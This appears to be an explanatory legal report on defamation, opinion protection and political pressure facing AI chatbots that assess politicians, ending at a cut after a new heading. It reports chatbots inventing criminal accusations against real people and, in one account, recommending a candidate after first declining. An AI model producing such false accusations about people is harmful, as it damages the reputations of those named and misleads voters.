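# Legal exposure and political pressure on AI systems that evaluate politicians

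## What AI systems say about politicians

Voters ask AI systems who the best candidate is, how an officeholder has performed and whom to vote for. In this report, an assessment is an AI answer that describes, compares, scores or ranks politicians, or recommends how to vote, and a provider is the company that offers the system to the public. No single law governs assessments. Depending on its content and where the voter lives, an assessment can fall under defamation law, the immunity that some countries grant to online platforms, the rules on campaign finance and political advertising, consumer protection law, or the election rules of the European Union and Brazil. Politicians who hold office can also use it to press a provider without going to court.

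A voter asks a chatbot whether Ada Vale, a fictional senator seeking re-election, deserves another term. The chatbot answers in four sentences, and different laws apply to each.

| Sentence in the answer | What it is | Law that may reach it |
|---|---|---|
| "Senator Vale missed 41 of 200 votes." | A true statement of fact | Consumer protection law, if officials treat a one-sided choice of facts as deceptive |
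| "Prosecutors investigated her for bribery." | A false statement of fact | Defamation law, and platform immunity if it covers text that an AI system writes |
| "She is among the least effective senators." | A value judgment | Defamation law's line between fact and opinion, and rules against political bias |
| "Vote for her opponent." | A recommendation | Campaign finance and advertising rules, and outright bans such as Brazil's |

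A value judgment is a statement that nobody can prove true or false. Some statements do not fit neatly into one row. If Vale missed those 41 votes while she was in hospital, the first sentence is true but misleading. The third might be the chatbot's own verdict or a garbled report of a published ranking, which a reader could check. In the European Union, some duties apply to the service as a whole rather than to individual sentences.

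### The systems involved

General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on any subject, and their providers try to keep them from taking sides, but users can often get a recommendation anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. When she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, Claude advised her to choose the sitting mayor, Karen Bass, over a rival from the City Council. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) reports that the models tested would usually recommend a party when pressed. Not every provider tries to keep its chatbot neutral. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*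 (Bernard, 2026) found no clear election policy at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and cited a newspaper report that Grok readily endorses candidates.

AI search summaries reach people who never chose to use a chatbot, because search engines show them above the ordinary results. Google has been inconsistent about showing them for election queries. In a quick test by Bernard in June 2026, Google's default search showed no AI text for these queries, while Gemini and the separate "AI Mode" search answered them. But *Electoral Hallucinations*, a report by the British think tank Demos, tested five services during the 2026 Scottish campaign, including Google's AI Overviews.

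When a chatbot is built into a social network, users can easily share its answers. Grok is built into the social network X, and in 2024 only X's paying subscribers could use it. Even so, false election information from Grok spread across several networks and reached millions of people, according to a letter from five states' secretaries of state reported by Fortune (2024). They said that Grok repeated the information for ten days before the company corrected it. The harm that a falsehood such as the bribery sentence does to its subject grows with the number of people who read it.

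Voting advice applications are older and work quite differently. A voter answers a fixed questionnaire, and the tool matches the answers to the positions of parties or candidates by a method that its makers nearly always publish. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is among the most widely used. Atkinson and Saproza write out a formula of the usual kind, which gives each party *j* a score:

$$\text{score}_j = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

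Here *x* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z* is the party's position, and *w* is the importance the voter gives the issue. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on an 11-point immigration scale and gives the issue an importance of 5, while a party stands at 6. The party loses 15 points (3 × 5). On taxes, the two are one step apart and the voter gives the issue an importance of 2, so the party loses 2 more points and ends at −17. The party closest to zero ranks first. Anyone who disputes the result can redo the calculation. A chatbot's advice comes with no such calculation, though Gemini 3 Flash picked the same party as the formula for just under 70% of the 6,022 German voters in the study.

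Advocacy groups and other nonprofits that rate politicians can have chatbots score each item in a politician's record, then publish the totals as a scorecard. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tried such scoring on the actions of US presidents and ranked administrations by their average scores. It is easier to tell who is speaking in a published scorecard than in a private chat, because a human organization has chosen the items and put its name to the result.

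A chatbot run by a campaign is an easier case than one whose provider has no declared stake in the race. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic* reported that Wiener's campaign in San Francisco put up a parody bot of Chan, his rival. The bot runs on Anthropic's technology and disparages Chan's record in reply to visitors' questions, which makes it an attack ad in a new format.

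### How an answer comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting the most probable continuation of the text before it. It learned the probabilities from a vast body of writing, and generating text this way does not involve checking whether a sentence is true. If Vale's name often appears in news stories beside that of a colleague whom prosecutors did investigate, a sentence accusing Vale of bribery may be a probable continuation even though no one ever wrote one.

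The provider then trains the model further. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards its models for responses that reflect chosen values, including treating different political viewpoints in equal depth. It also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation on its website and includes rules on political neutrality. Users do not normally see these instructions as they chat.

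A model has no information about events after its training ends unless the system searches the web. Providers rely heavily on search for election questions. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 versions of questions about the 2026 midterms, they searched 92% and 95% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company includes source links in answers that use search. These answers draw on what other people have written, including the candidates themselves. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that current tools probably favor candidates who are louder in the local press and on social media. In response, some campaign strategists now publish more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

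A chatbot's answer also depends on how the user words the question. Chris Johnson, a Georgia voter, asked ChatGPT which candidate in a Republican primary was the most libertarian and met resistance. When he told it to go by voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger. Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours with ChatGPT on his ballot, and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) printed parts of the exchange. The chatbot would not tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Because tone can matter as well as content, OpenAI tests its models on both neutral and politically charged questions, as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes.

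Vale's four sentences may have four different origins. The missed votes could come from an official roll-call page, and the bribery claim from the model's learned patterns or a rival's website. "Least effective" might come from a think tank's ranking. The recommendation might follow from the voter's own remark, two messages earlier, that attendance matters most. Who made a statement matters in defamation law, and platform immunity depends on whether someone else supplied it. The author could be the provider, the people whose writing the model learned from or retrieved, or the user, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models select sources. Atkinson and Saproza think even full disclosure would leave some uncertainty, because the method is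 probabilistic and nobody can explain with certainty why a given voter got a given recommendation.

### Why the answer changes

An AI system that is asked the same question twice will probably word its answers differently. At each step the model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most likely word, so the same question should produce the same answer.

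*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) repeated its questions over the campaign. Some of the models it tested had the temperature set to zero and no web access, yet their answers still shifted in small, irregular ways. The shifts did not track the news, and a model update would have produced a single jump, so the usual explanations did not fit and the cause remained unknown. Kulp (2025) covered the project for a general audience in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

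Differences between products are larger. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a website that put identical voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day, found that at least one of the four named a different candidate 42% of the time over a 30-day period. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* found that two models scoring the same presidential action on the same day disagreed about whether it was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. The two figures are compatible, because four chatbots have more chances to disagree than two, and choosing between rivals in a close race requires a finer judgment than rating an action good or bad. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments* also found more change between days than within one day, most likely because the order of the items on the list had changed.

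This instability makes it harder to prove in court what a chatbot said. An editor can read a newspaper article before it is printed, and every reader sees the same words. The bribery sentence may have appeared on only one voter's screen, and no employee of the provider read it first. Vale's lawyers may be unable to reproduce it, and without a screenshot or the provider's logs, they might struggle to show that the chatbot ever produced it.

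### How many people ask

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Three weeks later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Much of the gap between the polls is probably due to their questions, since AP-NORC counted intentions as well as use and asked about AI in general, while Pew asked about chatbots.

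*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May 2026 Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates and 62% said they were likely to use Google Search. The 62% figure does not measure exposure to AI summaries, given what Bernard found about Google's default search, and caucusai acknowledges that the share of political searches with a summary is unknown. Change Research also recruited respondents through online ads and text messages, so they may be more comfortable online than the electorate as a whole.

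The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had sought political information from a chatbot.

The Dutch figures show how strongly age matters. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, researchers asked 1,220 members of the LISS panel, a standing survey panel in the Netherlands, how likely they were to turn to ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) gives the results:

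| Age | Likely | Maybe | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, extrapolated the overall figure of one in ten to about 1.8 million citizens, which is too high because it counts a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. The age pattern is better supported, since Change Research found a similar one in the United States, where 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65. These are minorities in both countries, but many elections are decided by fewer votes.

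### Defamation, and what an incumbent can do besides sue

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that someone communicates to a third party and that damages the person's reputation. It is called libel in writing and slander in speech. Most legal systems also require some degree of fault. In the United States, the requirement is strict for public officials, who must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A dentist whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud will usually have less to prove than a senator would.

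But the dentist can do little more than complain to the provider and sue. As an incumbent, Vale can question the provider's executives at a hearing, urge an agency to send investigators, press a department to reconsider the provider's government contracts, or sponsor a bill that would raise its costs. A president or governor can direct agencies instead of urging them. Vale's opponent has none of these powers if he holds no office.

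These powers also reach further than a lawsuit. Vale cannot win a defamation case over the 41 missed votes, because she did miss them. But officials can hold a hearing or threaten a contract without proving that anything was false, so the true sentence and the value judgment are as exposed as the bribery claim. Officials can also use these powers properly, and an agency may have good reason to investigate a provider that deceives voters, whichever side benefits. It is hard for outsiders to tell what the motive is, and a vague rule can change a company's behavior before anyone enforces it. An opinion piece in The New Republic, citing the legal policy institute the Brennan Center, made this argument about the Trump administration's order on "woke AI", which concerns the models that federal agencies buy. It argued that companies over-comply with such a vague standard rather than risk finding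 out what it means.

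## The case for treating AI assessments as protected opinion

Free-speech lawyers argue that the law should leave most AI assessments of politicians alone. They say that criticism of people in office deserves more protection than any other speech, and that voters have a right to receive it, even when a machine wrote it. Their argument covers the verdict that Senator Vale is among the least effective senators and the advice to vote for her opponent, but it does not excuse a false accusation of bribery.

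### Actual malice

In 1960 The New York Times printed an advertisement seeking money for Martin Luther King Jr.'s legal defense. The ad described police action against civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that an official who sues over criticism of official conduct must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This protection applied even though the Times was paid to run the ad.

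The justices reasoned that people who argue about government will sometimes get facts wrong, and that critics who had to guarantee every detail would also keep quiet about true things. The National Constitution Center's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan* reproduces the best-known passage, which calls for "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open" debate even when it includes sharp attacks on officials.

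Later decisions held that a publisher is reckless only if it seriously doubted the statement or was highly aware that it was probably false. This test is awkward to apply to a chatbot, because no employee read the sentence before the voter did. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a new theory of how a plaintiff might prove malice in a pending suit against Google. But actual malice matters only once a court has found a false statement of fact, and a different rule protects value judgments.

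### Where opinion ends

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a separate privilege for opinion. Michael Milkovich, an Ohio high school wrestling coach, had testified at a hearing about a match. A newspaper column then declared that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied at the hearing. Ohio's courts treated the column as protected opinion, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can hurt Jones as much as "Jones is a liar", because both imply that the speaker knows Jones lied.

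The Court still required that a statement on a matter of public concern be provable as false before anyone can be liable for it. A judge therefore asks whether a reasonable reader would take the words to state or imply a fact, and whether evidence could show that fact to be true or false. The column was not protected because it implied that the coach had committed perjury, and transcripts of his testimony could settle whether he had.

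The Court referred to cases "where a media defendant is involved" and left open whether its rule covers other defendants. An AI company is not obviously a media defendant, but this probably matters little, because judges have since applied the rule to a credit rating agency, a directory of lawyers and a market research firm without dwelling on the distinction.

Opinions are sometimes divided into deductive and evaluative, and only evaluative opinions are legally safe. A deductive opinion is a conclusion about what happened, so it can be false. "Vale must have taken the money" is deductive, however the chatbot hedges it. "Vale is a weak senator" is evaluative because it depends on what one wants from a senator.

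A speaker who discloses the true facts behind an opinion gets further protection, because readers can then judge for themselves whether the conclusion follows. A federal appeals court protected a book reviewer who had accused an author of "sloppy journalism", because the review gave its reasons. Colorado's highest court did the same for a broadcaster who had called a living-will package a "scam" and told viewers why. By this reasoning, a chatbot is safer if it writes "Vale missed 41 of 200 votes, so I would call her ineffective" than if it gives the verdict alone. But the facts must be right, and under *Milkovich* incomplete facts can also carry a false implication. If Vale missed those votes while she was in hospital, citing them without saying so may be riskier than giving the verdict alone.

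### Ratings in court

No court has ruled on an AI system's rating of a politician. The nearest precedents concern bonds, websites, lawyers and software.

In the Tenth Circuit case *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999), a Colorado school district had hired two agencies other than Moody's to rate its bonds. Less than two hours after the sale opened, Moody's published an unsolicited article giving the district's debt a "negative" outlook. Buyers cancelled orders, and the district repriced the bonds at a loss of $769,000. It sued, alleging that Moody's had published the article in revenge and relied on old information. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that two analysts could weigh the same accurate facts differently and that the district had not identified any specific false statement a reader would find in the article.

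The alleged revenge made no difference, because US law protects opinion even when the speaker acts out of ill will. If a provider marked Vale down because she had sponsored a bill to regulate AI, she could complain publicly about the motive, but under this ruling she could not sue over it. The court also warned that an opinion with "materially false components" should not escape liability merely because the publisher calls it an opinion.

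Search King, an Oklahoma company, brokered advertising on websites that ranked highly on Google. Google deliberately lowered the company's own PageRank scores, which measure a page's importance using links. Traffic fell, and Search King sued Google for interfering with its contracts. The judge denied an injunction in January 2003 because the ranking was protected opinion, according to Internet Library's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*.

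PageRank resembles a chatbot's verdict more than a Moody's article does, because no analyst had formed a view of each page. CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing*, a post from a Princeton technology policy center, noted that such rankings "don't necessarily reflect the judgment of any person". It also quoted someone who said they were Search King's lawyer and who asked how one can "invent" an opinion, since Google had patented PageRank. The judge nevertheless ruled for Google again that May. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a paper that Google commissioned, cites that final ruling to argue that search results are fully protected speech. The precedent is weaker for AI than the paper's argument might suggest, because a person at Google had decided to lower these particular scores.

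The opinion defense may not cover claims about how a score was produced. In Google's next case, KinderStart, a directory of websites for parents, sued in 2006 over its search ranking. According to Search Engine Watch, the judge thought Google might be making a provably false statement if it presented scores as the unmodified output of its algorithm while changing them by hand. KinderStart never identified such a statement, and the judge permanently dismissed the case, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Google search rank claim thrown out for second time*. A provider that advertises its political ratings as free of human editing would be making a similar factual claim.

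Avvo's website scored lawyers from one to ten. John Henry Browne, a Seattle lawyer with 35 years' experience, received 5.5, apparently because of a recent disciplinary warning. He and another lawyer sued under Washington's consumer protection law, pointing out that Avvo rated its own chief executive above Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In *Browne v. Avvo* (2007), a federal judge in the Western District of Washington found the score debatable but "virtually impossible to prove wrong". Avvo kept its weights secret, but it repeatedly told readers that the scores involved judgment, and a reasonable person would know that someone else could weigh the same record differently.

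The research firm Gartner made stronger claims of objectivity and still won. It placed ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, among the "Niche Players" in a chart of the market. ZL sued, arguing that its product was measurably better than its main rival's and that Gartner boasted of a "rigorous mathematical model" and "ultimate objectivity". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Jeremy Fogel, who had also heard the KinderStart case, dismissed ZL's first complaint in October 2009 and its amended complaint in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2010). He held that a formula combining subjective assessments produces a subjective result, and that Gartner did not have to publish its data because the label did not imply any specific fact. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), but its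 ruling was unpublished and does not bind later courts.

These rulings would protect most scores that a chatbot gives to politicians. The weights in a scorecard express a view about what makes a good senator, and a court cannot prove that attendance deserves 60% of the total instead of 30%. Moody's, Avvo and Gartner each chose what to measure and published the results under their own names, but when a chatbot calls Vale ineffective in passing, perhaps nobody chose any criteria. Avvo and Gartner also told readers that they were giving opinions, while a chatbot may state a judgment in the same tone as a date of birth. A provider can fix that by having the system label its judgments. The lack of chosen criteria may not matter, because whether anyone can prove a sentence false depends on what it means, not on how its author arrived at it.

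### Scores computed from false data

The ratings cases are less reassuring when a score rests on a factual mistake. Suppose a chatbot scores senators out of 100 with this formula:

$$S = 0.6A + 0.4B$$

The score gives 60% of the weight to the percentage of votes attended and 40% to a mark for legislation. Vale attended 159 of 200 votes, or 79.5%, and her legislation mark is 50, so her score is 67.7. If the system misreads her 41 missed votes as 141, her attendance falls to 29.5% and her score to 37.7. The weights are still opinion, but the 30-point drop comes entirely from the misreading.

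If the chatbot prints "141 missed votes" beside the score, Vale can challenge that as a false statement of fact. If it prints only the score, 37.7, she has a harder case, because nobody could infer a specific falsehood from the number. Disclosing the underlying facts therefore protects an opinion when they are right but gives the plaintiff evidence when they are wrong. In *Avvo Defeats False Advertising Lawsuit Alleging Pay-to-Play*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long followed Avvo's cases, welcomed a 2018 ruling that protected the ratings. But he noted that an algorithm may misprocess its inputs or depart from its published description, and he called the idea that such a number cannot be false a "legal fiction".

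Courts have generally handled the facts and the score separately. In *Browne*, the plaintiffs also complained of errors in Avvo's profiles. That claim failed under the consumer protection statute because the site was free to use and the harm to lawyers was too indirect. The first reason might not protect a chatbot with paying subscribers. The judge did not hold that the Constitution protected the errors. In a later case, a lawyer challenged both a score of 3.1 and an inaccurate entry about his Virginia bar status, and lost on both, according to Bloomberg Law's *Avvo Beats Attorney’s Suit Over Rating, Virginia Bar Status* (2020).

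The better reading of these cases is that a false input can be challenged when the answer states or clearly implies it. Even then, Vale, as a public official, would have to prove actual malice, and misreading a number is ordinarily a mistake that falls short of that standard. Her case would be stronger if she had reported the error and the provider had kept publishing it.

### Europe's rule, and its insult laws

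European law reaches a similar result in a different way. In 1975 the Austrian journalist Peter Michael Lingens accused Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of "the basest opportunism" for defending a party leader who had served in the SS. Kreisky brought a private prosecution, and the Austrian courts fined Lingens because he could not prove the accusation was true.

In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found that Lingens's conviction violated his freedom of expression. It held that politicians knowingly expose themselves to scrutiny and must tolerate more criticism than private people. It also held that a law requiring proof of a value judgment is impossible to satisfy, because only facts can be proved. The facts behind Lingens's criticism were undisputed. In later cases, including *Jerusalem v. Austria* (2001), the court added that a value judgment with no factual basis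 may be excessive.

That last condition makes the European rule more demanding for an AI system. A US court could dismiss Vale's complaint about "least effective" because nobody can prove the phrase false, but a European court could also ask what supported it. Her attendance and her bills would provide that support if the chatbot had cited them, but a phrase produced from word patterns might have none. European law also has no general equivalent of actual malice, although courts consider whether a publisher acted responsibly.

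Some countries give politicians extra protection from insult, which is in tension with *Lingens*. Section 188 of the German Criminal Code covers insults and defamation connected with a person's role in public life, if they are likely to make that person's public work considerably harder. Parliament widened it in 2021 to include plain insult, with a maximum of three years in prison, compared with two for publicly insulting anyone else. In 2024 police searched the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared an image mocking Robert Habeck, then the economy minister, as a "professional moron". Prosecutors later dropped the insult allegation. The section was still law in 2025, when the far-right AfD introduced a bill to repeal it.

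Supporters of section 188 argue that abuse drives people out of politics, especially local politicians with no security staff. That is a real harm, but punishing insults to politicians more severely than insults to their constituents reverses the principle in *Lingens* that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals. Section 188 is unlikely to apply directly to a chatbot's answer. The offense requires intent, German criminal law punishes people instead of companies, and "ineffective" is too mild to count as an insult in most contexts. A user who gets a chatbot to write something cruder and posts it is a more plausible defendant.

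### Whether AI output is speech at all

The argument for protection depends on a chatbot's answers counting as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, the Free Speech Center at MTSU reported.

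Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought the ruling was plainly wrong because speech consists of stringing words together. But he also found the defense evasive. Character AI relied on the rights of listeners, which let it avoid admitting that it published the words, so it could still deny being a publisher in a defamation case. Providers would like to claim speech protection for their output while denying that they publish it, and a court may eventually make them choose.

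The parties settled the case before an appeal could resolve the question. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that the courts had still given no definitive guidance. OpenAI has since raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the claim concerns the company's conduct.

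Lawyers on both sides draw on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could moderate political content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without ruling on whether the laws were valid, but a majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, and that the government may not intervene to achieve a balance of views it prefers. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands such decisions to an AI tool has made an expressive choice. Conway cited that passage, which is not binding, in *Garcia*. The Florida case continues. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) describes a ruling that sent the law to trial even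 though the judge doubted that anyone could comply with it.

In August 2026 a judge in San Jose ruled that personalized feeds for minors are a "mirror" of the users' own interests and so are not protected speech, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026). The ruling answered part of the question that *Moody* had left open. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticized the result, under which blocking a post counts as speech by the platform but recommending one does not.

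The mirror argument could weaken the claim to opinion protection for chatbots designed to be as neutral as possible. If a voter says that attendance matters most and the system applies that preference, a court might treat the resulting recommendation as the voter's own view. The comparison with a feed is imperfect, because a feed only arranges other people's posts while a chatbot writes new sentences. Still, a provider that tells regulators its system has no political views will find it harder to argue in court that the system's answers express political views.

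The deeper objection is that nobody means what a chatbot writes. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the *Garcia* court that the output lacks human intent and comes from statistical methods. Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person communicates anything when a model generates text. Both fear that constitutional protection would stop legislatures from addressing harms specific to AI. Bhardwaj (2026) makes a related argument for holding the companies accountable in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*.

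The best argument for protecting AI assessments rests on the rights of the people who read them. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Corbin Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and that letting officials decide what answers an AI may give would be worse than protecting it. He now works for NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought the *Moody* cases, so he is not a disinterested party. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he compared a language model to a video camera, a tool with no rights of its own that people use to speak and learn. He added that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, though Aristotle has no rights under the US Constitution. He put the companies' own rights last. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that users' interests come first, but stressed that the protection has limits. Megan Iorio of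 the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of the choices developers make are expressive and many are not.

The reader's claim is strongest for political assessments. If the output had no protection, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticize incumbents while allowing them to praise incumbents. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Branum, who defends chatbot output, makes the same point with the example of a law that would permit only answers recognizing two genders. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that Conway's ruling broke with the tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling.

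The argument from missing intent is also weaker than it seems, because defamation law depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. If a voter can understand "prosecutors investigated her for bribery" well enough for it to damage Vale, the same voter can understand "she is among the least effective senators" well enough to learn from it or reject it. It would be odd for a court to treat the output as meaningful when deciding liability but not when deciding whether it is protected opinion.

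### The ranking of Senator Vale and the advice to vote against her

"She is among the least effective senators" would probably be protected in the United States if it stood alone, because "effective" could mean passing bills, blocking them, winning money for her state or helping constituents. A California court once held that calling someone "an incompetent surgeon" could be proved false, but that claim can be tested against professional standards, and senators have no agreed equivalent. More precise claims are riskier. "A think tank ranked her 97th of 100" is a factual claim about a publication, and if the think tank ranked her 12th, the claim would be false even if it were labeled as opinion.

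"Vote for her opponent" is safer still from a defamation suit, because it is advice rather than a factual claim. If courts accept that AI output is speech, a law banning AI systems from giving such advice would restrict political speech based on its content, and US courts rarely uphold such laws. Campaign finance rules raise separate issues. Giving reasons for the advice can create defamation risk, however. "Vote for her opponent, who has never been under investigation" may imply that Vale has been, and a court could treat that implication as a statement of fact.

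## The case for holding AI companies liable for false statements

The protection for opinion does not cover the false sentence about Senator Vale and bribery. People who want AI companies held liable for such sentences argue that a false accusation of a crime harms a politician just as it harms anyone else. They add that the company designed the system, released it knowing that it makes things up, and earns money from it, while the person accused usually cannot see the system's answers, let alone correct them. *David vs Goliath* (2025), a column on the conservative website Hot Air, compares AI companies to tabloids, which also get things wrong and still have to defend libel suits.

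Supporters of liability often add that a newspaper would be liable for printing the same sentence, which is only partly true when the sentence is about an incumbent. A newspaper that wrongly reports a bribery investigation of a senator is not liable if its editors honestly believed the report, because *Sullivan* requires actual malice. If a reporter made the investigation up, the newspaper can be held liable because the reporter knew the report was false. A chatbot can make up an investigation without anyone knowing that the claim is false, and courts are still working out how to treat such cases.

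### The suits so far

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, was probably the first politician to threaten to sue over a chatbot's answer. ChatGPT had told users that he went to prison over a bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood was the whistleblower, and nobody had charged him. In 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the first step in an Australian defamation claim. He dropped the case in February 2024 because OpenAI had corrected the answer and a trial would have been expensive, according to the Federalist Society's *When AI Defames*.

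*Walters v. OpenAI* reached judgment. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary described the radio host Mark Walters as "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. OpenAI asked the Georgia court to dismiss his claim, but Judge Tracie Cason refused in January 2024 without giving reasons, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. In May 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the words as fact, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters had suffered no damage.

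*Battle v. Microsoft* arose after Microsoft's Bing combined the biography of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with the criminal record of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. A Maryland judge sent the case to private arbitration, which makes a precedent less likely, as the Federalist Society points out. A chatbot that confused Vale with her colleague would make the same kind of error.

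Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the clearest financial losses. Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that former customers said they had cancelled contracts after reading the claim. One contract was worth $150,000. The company sued in March 2025 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) says the case looks considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and can point to lost business.

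Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has sued two companies, including Meta. Fortune reported that a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign posted a screenshot of an answer from Meta's AI in August 2024. According to Starbuck's suit, filed in April 2025, Meta's AI generated a claim that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He and Meta settled in August 2025, and he later advised the company on AI bias.

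That October he sued Google over answers from its AI products. The complaint lists 22 statements, including that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not contended that any of them are true. Its spokesperson said that most of the claims concerned hallucinations, or falsehoods that a model makes up, in Google's older chatbot Bard, and that the company had dealt with them in 2023, PPC Land reported. On July 24, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

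James Keene, a former FBI informant whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is also suing Google. He alleges that AI Overviews showed searchers text saying he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let him proceed with his claims over three of the four statements, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026).

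Neither ruling against Google decided that the company had defamed anyone. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard is especially easy to meet, because the plaintiff needs to show only that success is possible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, calls the state's rules "unusually permissive". Federal courts require a plausible claim, so Keene's victory is probably a better guide to how other judges would rule.

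### Publication to a single user

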